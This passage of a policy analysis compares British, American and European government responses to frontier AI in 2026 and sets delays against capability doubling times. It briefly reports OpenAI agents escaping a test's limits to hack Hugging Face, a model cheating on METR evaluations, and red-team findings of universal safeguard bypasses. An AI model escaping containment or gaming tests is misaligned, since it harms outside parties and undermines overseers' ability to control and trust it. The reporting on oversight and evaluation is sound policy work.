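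In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, because some models do much better when testers pay for more computing (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A poorly funded institute might therefore produce a quick but falsely reassuring result, and officials would then lose far more time than the quick test had saved.

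A comparison of only two countries cannot cleanly separate these causes. Britain's money, access to the top of government and stable staff all came from the same political decision to treat the subject as urgent, and governments that make such a decision may also take other steps that help. The comparison does rule out the idea that a task force is bound to start faster than a new unit in an old agency.

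The British institute may also have saved time for other governments. In May 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for free. Several other national institutes, including the American one, now use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who clearly admire the British institute. A new institute that adopts Inspect can skip part of the work that took up the British institute's first year.

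### Access that others can withdraw

The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* said that the government planned to give it a basis in law, and Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024) also mentioned promised legislation. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no legal power to compel anyone, so the promised law has now taken longer than setting up the institute and testing its first 16 models.

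For most of that time, the institute could rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so.

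On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. According to a Politico report cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American agencies had finished testing them. A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

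The institute regained access 17 days after the report. By then the models had been on public sale for almost three weeks, so the institute could no longer look for flaws in these releases before customers had them. It had moved into the prime minister's office two months earlier, but that did not prevent the loss of access. A British law would not have solved the problem entirely either. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a company facing conflicting demands from two governments might delay its British release.

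The European Union chose legal powers over speed. The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 and planned for about 140 staff. Under the AI Act as passed that year, developers of general-purpose models had new duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than 30 months after creating the office. From that date it can demand access to a model, fine its developer and order the model off the European market. Britain began testing unreleased models within ten months, but it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The European approach should work better when a company refuses to cooperate.

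### From test result to action

A test shortens response time only if someone acts on the result. The institute does not approve models or stop releases. It says its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it leaves decisions to companies and ministers.

Developers have acted on some of its findings. In 2025 the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new ways of getting past all of a model's safeguards at once, and Beaumont says the institute helped fix critical ones. This counts as a result under the definition of response time used here, because a government test changed a product the public uses. It may be the best evidence that either institute has made anyone safer sooner.

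Beaumont says that a project with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Most of these were successful attacks in a public contest where many people tried to trick the same systems, so the total is not a count of separate flaws that someone then repaired.

Even for the better cases, the institute has not published the dates when it reported each weakness and when the developer fixed it. With those dates, outsiders could compare its record with those of the companies' own testers and private security firms, which might have found the same flaws a week later or not at all. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that test findings feed into daily contact with companies and strengthen safeguards in real systems. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much time the institute saves.

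Cases where a British test led quickly to a decision by ministers are even harder to find. The minister who spoke in the Lords about Mythos and Fable said that early access had helped to identify risks in advance, but did not name any action the government then took. The strongest government action on those models came from the US government that June. Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a Commerce Department directive, and OpenAI limited its next release at the administration's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The United States had the smaller testing institute but acted more forcefully because its government has far more leverage over companies based there.

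The institute also cannot prevent some harms. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that its testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The example is a little unfair to the testers, who mainly study weapons, hacking and loss of control. Still, assessing one danger quickly does not protect against dangers that nobody was testing for or that a company chooses to tolerate.

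A more relevant case for the institute came in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Britain had by then spent three years building one of the world's best AI testing teams. Yet on 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, still had to ask the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

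## What happened in Washington in 2026, by date

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

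Counting the American government's response from that day makes it look slightly faster than it was, because Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials and some of its partners had been using it for several weeks.

| Date | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 21 April | 14 | CISA still has no access to it |
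| 5 May | 28 | CAISI announces three testing agreements |
| 21 May | 44 | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order |
| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | 63 | First reports of a halt to CAISI's publications |
| 1 August | 116 | Deadline for the testing framework |
| 29 September | 175 | AI companies sign an accord with Trump |
| 4 October | 180 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
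| 15 October | 191 | The Force adopts its charter |
| 2 December | 239 | NSA publicly urges faster replacement of older encryption |
| 31 December | 268 | Deadline for companies to hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | 299 | Deadline for minimum standards under the accord |
| 12 February 2027 | 311 | The Force's report is due, counting from its charter |

Official documents and company announcements support most of these dates. The reasons for the delays are much less certain, because most accounts of the administration's internal arguments come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

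### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic gave the model to 11 other named organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 unnamed ones. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that about 150 organisations had it by June. Most used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

Some of the first repairs involved no government agency. Mythos found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, who had fixed it by the day of the announcement.

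At least three government bodies had access to the model within two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA cited two unnamed sources who said the agency was using it. British intelligence officials had said they could use it through the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI was reportedly testing it too. CAISI and the British institute already had arrangements for examining Anthropic's models, so neither had to start by negotiating with an unfamiliar company. This is some of the better evidence that a testing body can save time once it is running.

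The NSA got the model despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off and make its suppliers do the same, calling the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the action, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The NSA has since received exemptions in its dealings with Anthropic.

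Citing two unnamed sources, Axios' *Scoop* on CISA reported on 21 April that CISA, which helps protect banks, power plants and hospitals, did not have Mythos. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, so its officials knew about the danger. A week later CISA still did not have the model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), and had been waiting for at least 21 days.

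Nobody has publicly explained the wait. CISA was in turmoil, and its acting director had just told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like", but Axios could not establish whether this had slowed its request. The quarrel with Anthropic may also have contributed. White House officials were looking for ways around a ban on agencies using the company's products, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among those negotiating access for more civilian agencies. But the ban cannot fully explain the wait, because the Commerce Department, also a civilian agency, had the model.

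It is also hard to say how much harm the wait did. Software companies with access were already fixing their own products. But security teams at utilities and hospitals often rely on CISA to tell them which flaws to fix first, and CISA could not use Mythos to check which ones were easiest to exploit.

### The dispute over who should test models

On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gave the fullest public account of CAISI's testing to date, reporting more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies could take part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

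The announcement was removed on Friday 8 May, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), which cites a Washington Post report that the White House found it sensitive. By Monday afternoon its web address led to an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to questions.

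The White House was considering a different arrangement, proposed by ONCD (Cairncross's office), that would put a centre for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku report in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that Commerce officials objected and that one person described the argument as a "knife fight".

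The intelligence agencies have a strong claim to test models for hacking ability, because breaking into computers is part of the NSA's work. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA access to the best hacking tools, though he thought Commerce should have a role too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Uren also argued against giving intelligence agencies the whole job, because some models may help people make biological or chemical weapons and the NSA has no particular expertise in those.

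The "knife fight" is less well documented than the number of articles about it suggests. Uren took his account from the Washington Post, and Defense One (2026) also cited the Post for the split between the agencies. The Post's reporters spoke to several people, all anonymous. The announcement's disappearance is independent evidence of tension, but it does not show who was fighting or why.

The dispute doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from testing, since CAISI already had its agreements and the NSA had Mythos. But it made it harder to decide which agency companies should deal with and whose results would count. Some planning had begun before the Mythos announcement. According to one unnamed source, ONCD was already working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models for federal, state and local governments. The 56 days between the announcement and the executive order therefore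 can't all be counted as time spent designing a response to Mythos.

### The cancelled signing

Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported on 8 May that an early version of the order already lacked mandatory tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 May that the draft asked developers to share their models at least 90 days before public release and included several layers of government review. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony shortly beforehand.

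Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him the night before that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review might become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also relays a report that the heads of some leading AI companies could not attend. Trump's objections to the order are a more convincing reason than their absence, because he stated them on the record and they fit the later change to the order.

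The text the White House issued on 2 June is nearly the same as the leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in full. Pompilio (2026) also observed this in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The period of government access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. The final version also names the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, as one of the officials to consult, whereas the draft named only NIST's director.

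The leaked text of the May draft contains neither the formal mandate for CAISI nor the reporting requirements for companies that The Next Web reported. It never mentions CAISI, gives NIST's director only a consulting role, and makes companies' participation voluntary. The Next Web may have been describing an earlier version, but the version closest to the cancelled signing would have given CAISI no more formal authority than the final order did.

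Some of what Sacks reportedly won was already in the draft. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that he and another official pushed for a ban on compulsory licensing, and that he secured a voluntary framework. The May draft contained the ban in identical words, so he may have obtained it before the leak. The change after 21 May that mattered most to companies was the shorter access period. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, suggested in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that this was probably a compromise between parts of the government.

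Postponing Trump's signing from 21 May delayed the 60-day deadline for a testing framework by 12 days, from 20 July to 1 August. The change to the access period could matter much more. A company that might have let the government examine a model for 90 days would now offer at most 30, so officials and software makers could have up to 60 fewer days to find and repair flaws before others got the model. Sacks saw this change as an improvement because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

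### Three leaders and three advisers

The order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for designing a classified benchmark and a voluntary testing framework. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. CAISI, which is part of NIST, had run more than 40 evaluations by then, but the order gave it no task by name.

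Although six offices are involved, the NSA's director alone decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers cannot veto that decision. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, said a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", Breaking Defense reports.

ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting, according to Horizon. As a coordinating office, it was supposed to help agencies agree, a role that was difficult to combine with its own proposal to move their work into the intelligence community. The final order had existing agencies share the work instead of creating the new centre. That avoided the start-up period of a new organisation, though the three lead offices still had to build a benchmark together.

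The benchmark covers only hacking. The order names no lead agency and sets no deadline for dealing with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but officials would have to decide separately what to do about the result.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, according to Gizmodo's account. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

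On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His letter said that CAISI had published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe ones. The concern is reasonable, because companies can change what they buy in response to a published test without waiting for an official to act. If a report would explain how to get past a model's safeguards, that is a reason to withhold those details, but not every result.

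The White House announced on Monday 3 August that the testing framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies outside the talks could not see the rules, and the administration had no plans to publish them, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

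Information about the framework's contents also comes from unnamed people. The framework would cover a model only if it is closed, meaning that users cannot download it, and has state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. During the government's review, companies would keep the model in a secure environment and log who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

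Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers will use, but they would find problems later, leaving companies less time to fix them. If testers found a serious flaw in the last week before release, the company would have to delay the release or ignore the warning.

Companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). On the same day, Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted a flexible arrangement instead. The voluntary framework also took time to prepare, at 60 days, but officials can revise it with a few telephone calls, which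 is easier than changing a regulation.

It is not clear when companies began using the new framework. On 27 August, 86 days after Trump signed the order, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He would not say which companies were taking part, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not show the programme was fully operating. In September the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished testing them. This implies that some American testing was under way, but it may not have been under the new framework, because CAISI had been testing models since 2024.

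### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

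*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head the task force. Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). He said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, Fortune reported. Working with infrastructure operators is normally CISA's job, but neither head comes from CISA.

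The Force adopted its charter quickly, which suggests that the coordinating office had little trouble getting started. Its 120-day report, if on time, will come 311 days after the Mythos announcement, and a report alone changes nothing outside government.

The Force's work on the accord may produce a response sooner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January.

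If the companies meet the December deadline, the Force will have helped to change something outside government within 88 days of its announcement, which would be a good result for a body with no stated powers. However, the companies had signed the accord before the Force existed, and a White House official could probably have set the same dates. Once hired, an auditor may take months to find a problem, and because the accord is voluntary, the government might have no way to make the company fix it.

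The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use January to learn how a company works, but couldn't check whether it met the standards until they were issued.

### Faster action by existing agencies

In June the administration used a Commerce Department directive to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the government acted within three weeks. Officials did not need to create a new body or wait for the framework that the executive order had requested a few days before the launch. The directive was a much stronger step than asking to test a model, because it changed what customers could use.

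The directive also affected the NSA, parts of which temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during what Defense One calls an export control dispute. The administration had lifted the restrictions by late August. The NSA had been using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, so a directive meant to reduce one danger may have interrupted work on another. A good coordinating office could have warned Commerce about the NSA's needs before the directive took effect.

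The suspension may also make companies less willing to show officials powerful models in future, if they think the tests could lead to an order to withdraw them. But companies might cooperate more readily if they think an early test will prevent a sudden suspension after release. There is too little public evidence so far to tell which effect is stronger. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary programme.

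VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused.

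On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move faster to newer forms of encryption, then published specific guidance. VandeHei says the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer standards were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

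If VandeHei's account is right, the NSA, an existing agency, heard about a danger from the companies, judged how serious it was and acted before anyone could exploit it. The NSA had an advantage because making and breaking codes is one of its oldest jobs. CAISI was told as well, so the newer body served as a contact even without public reports or a permanent director.

But the article names none of its sources, and the NSA has disputed reports that it asked companies to pause encryption research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei attributes the request to "the Trump administration", so another office could have made it. The NSA's public warning is the only part of its response that outsiders can date and read.

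VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. If confirmed, this would mean the government had been acting much faster and more forcefully than its public record suggests. It would also seem to conflict with Executive Order 14409, which says it does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Without the models' names and dates, outsiders cannot check the claim or tell whether the reviews prevented harm or only delayed useful products.

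CAISI has done 40 evaluations, so it is hard to accept VandeHei's general claim that the NSA is the only federal agency able to test top models properly. The claim may be true for encryption and the most advanced hacking.

### Turf, capacity and policy

The delays in this record had different causes, and a new agency could have shortened only some of them.

| Delay | Length | Likeliest cause | Quality of the evidence |
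|---|---|---|---|
| CISA waits for Mythos | At least 21 days | Missing capacity, perhaps with the Anthropic dispute | Weak; unnamed sources and no official explanation |
| Agencies argue over who tests | Some part of the 56 days before the order | Turf | Moderate; unnamed sources, plus a deleted announcement |
| Trump postpones the order | 12 days | Disagreement about policy | Strong; his own words and both texts |
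| Three offices prepare the benchmark and framework | 60 days | Missing capacity, possibly with turf | Weak; the work is secret |
| CAISI cannot publish its results | From 9 June at the latest, and still in November | Turf, with a preference for secrecy | Moderate; unnamed sources and a senator's letter |
| Open models stay outside the testing programme | No end date | Disagreement about policy | Fairly strong; consistent reports and public support for open models |
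| The public waits for the encryption warning | Ten weeks or more from the first private talks | Policy on secrecy | Weak; unnamed sources and a partial denial |

Turf competition was the easiest of the three to fix. Trump could have named a lead agency for testing the day after the Mythos announcement and told the other agencies to send it their specialists, without creating a new organisation. The proposal for a new centre seems to have made the dispute worse, because it would have taken work away from a department that already had testing agreements with companies. The centre would have had to save a good deal of time later to make up for the time spent arguing over its creation.

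A new body could not have settled the policy disagreements. Trump and some of his advisers thought that long government reviews would slow American companies, while some national security officials were more worried about a large cyberattack. The president had to choose between them. Direct access to the president, often recommended as a way to speed up an agency, slowed the order here when Sacks used it to object the night before the signing.

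On 4 August the White House told developers that it would leave open models out of the testing programme. The same day, Cairncross said he wanted the world to adopt American open models. Leaving them out was a choice about what to test, so giving the work to a faster agency would not have changed it. A dangerous open model is harder to control after release, because people who have downloaded it can keep using it whatever the developer or government decides.

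A new body could help most where capacity is missing, but only if it brings people and money. Besides its other staff losses, CISA had lost nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research organisation. Executive Order 14409 still made it one of the three leaders of the testing work and required it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools. That year the White House also proposed cutting CISA's budget by about another $700 million.

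## How government delays compare with the pace of AI

A 60-day wait matters a good deal more if AI models become much better at hacking in that time than if they barely improve. Judging the delays in Washington and London therefore requires a measure of how quickly AI improves. Several groups publish one, but none of these measures tracks danger directly, and most are least reliable for the newest models.

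### How quickly task length grows

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers give a model more than a hundred software tasks and run each one six times. They then fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

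Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers express the pace as a doubling time. That figure depends heavily on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

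METR is also running short of tasks that the best models fail. It warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated those attempts.

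The 89-day figure is probably a little too short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less, which lowers the estimated growth rate. A reasonable working figure is about four months, the doubling time that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's results after that correction. It covers the period since late 2024 and tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

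METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement.

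### Hacking and the jump in April

AISI tracks hacking separately, so its figures are more relevant to the events of 2026. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models it tested soon afterwards, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

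AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills needed for a real attack, and just six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, to compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write an exploit, the code that turns a known flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

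It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better than older models at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that experts had already checked with other AI tools.

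### How often new models appear

Release dates are the simplest measure of the pace of AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, and by 9 November it had issued two more versions, an average of one every 72 days. The White House's testing framework took 60 days to prepare, which is most of one such interval, and an average prototype contract at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) takes more than two intervals.

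Companies choose release dates partly for commercial reasons, and a new version number can mean a large improvement or almost none. Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. But a later version of Mythos Preview with the same name completed a simulated attack that no model had managed before. A government that reviewed models only when their names changed would have missed that improvement.

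### Delay divided by doubling time

If a government takes L days to act and a measure of capability doubles every D days, the measure doubles L/D times during the wait. It therefore grows by this factor:

growth during the delay = 2^(L/D)

If task length doubles every four months, it grows fourfold during an eight-month delay. The table gives the formula's results for four delays. Its last column uses a doubling time of eight months, which is also AISI's estimate from November 2025.

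| Delay | Length | Growth if D is 89 days | Growth if D is 4 months | Growth if D is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework under the June 2026 order | 60 days | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Average federal hire | About 100 days | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Average DIU prototype contract | About 172 days | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Defence budget cycle | 2 years | About 300 | 64 | 8 |

Doubling D halves the exponent, so the new growth factor is the square root of the old one. This hardly matters for the framework but makes a large difference for the budget cycle, where growth falls from 64-fold to eightfold. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, 64-fold growth would give models that succeed half the time on tasks that take a person more than four months of full-time work. Eightfold growth would only extend the horizon to tasks that take a person less than three weeks.

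Small errors in D also matter much more over long delays. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. It found that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring, since the formula uses only the doubling time. Yet if the true doubling time is within 10 per cent of four months, growth over two years could still be anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold, while growth over 60 days stays close to 1.4-fold. AISI's revision had a larger effect. Its November 2025 estimate implied eightfold growth over a budget cycle, and its estimate three months later implied about 34-fold.

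The formula can be used to value the time a new agency saves. With D at four months, cutting 50 days from a response reduces the growth during that response by a quarter, whether it originally took 100 days or 400. The time needed to start the agency must be weighed against this saving. The British and American testing institutes each took about 13 months to publish a first test, long enough for task length to double about three times at METR's average rate since 2023.

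### What the factor leaves out

A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as capable, let alone 64 times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps as the Celsius scale does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

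Results on tidy test tasks may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's.

If the gap stayed at 33 times, the calculation would not change, because real work would be about five doublings, or 20 months, behind the tests but would improve at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would change the calculation, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. That record covers only four months at one company. If the pattern continues, though, the doubling time D for practical work is longer than four months, and the last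 column of the table may be more accurate.

The formula also includes growth only in the danger, although better models help defenders too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, said that in under three weeks such models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired hackers probe a system for weaknesses. If the people who repair software get each new model first, their work speeds up along with the threat, but installing the repairs in hospitals and water companies speeds up much less.

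### Does harm follow capability?

Some researchers think government delays shouldn't be compared with D. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability. Companies and public services may take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. On this view, a two-year budget cycle is less alarming than a factor of 64 makes it look. They argue that governments should use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

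Tests on real work support part of this argument. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

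But adoption is sometimes very quick. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) uses the term "speed asymmetry" for the gap between the minutes an employee needs to start using an AI tool and the months or years a government rule takes. It gives the example of British civil servants, who were already using chatbots widely when the Cabinet Office warned them in 2023 not to enter sensitive data. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure either speed. Still, the example counts against the view that slow adoption will give governments time, because data can leak long before an organisation has changed how it works.

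Other harms need hardly any adoption, since one capable group with one model may be enough for a serious cyberattack. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, describes Mythos as a "dangerous threshold effect". AI could improve steadily for years without doing harm, then suddenly become dangerous once it crosses a threshold. IAPS, a policy institute, urged governments in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the trend in AI's hacking ability as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

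Sudden jumps also make short delays more harmful. A model seven months ahead of trend has roughly the effect of adding seven months to L, so a 60-day delay behaves like one of nine months. At a four-month doubling time, growth during the delay rises from 1.4-fold to nearly fivefold. This calculation mixes two measures, so it is only an illustration, but it is the best argument against relying on a reassuring average.

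Both sides have a point, but about different dangers. The timeline from Kapoor and his co-authors is more useful where harm requires thousands of organisations to change how they work, as with AI deciding who gets welfare benefits. For hacking and perhaps biological weapons, the relevant date is when the first dangerous group gets a capable enough model, which can be well after the first demonstration. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and if other developers had only kept to the trend, they would have reached the same level around November 2026. The White House finished its testing framework in early August, before that date. A project that had to wait for the next defence budget would have missed it by more than a year.

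### If AI speeds up AI research

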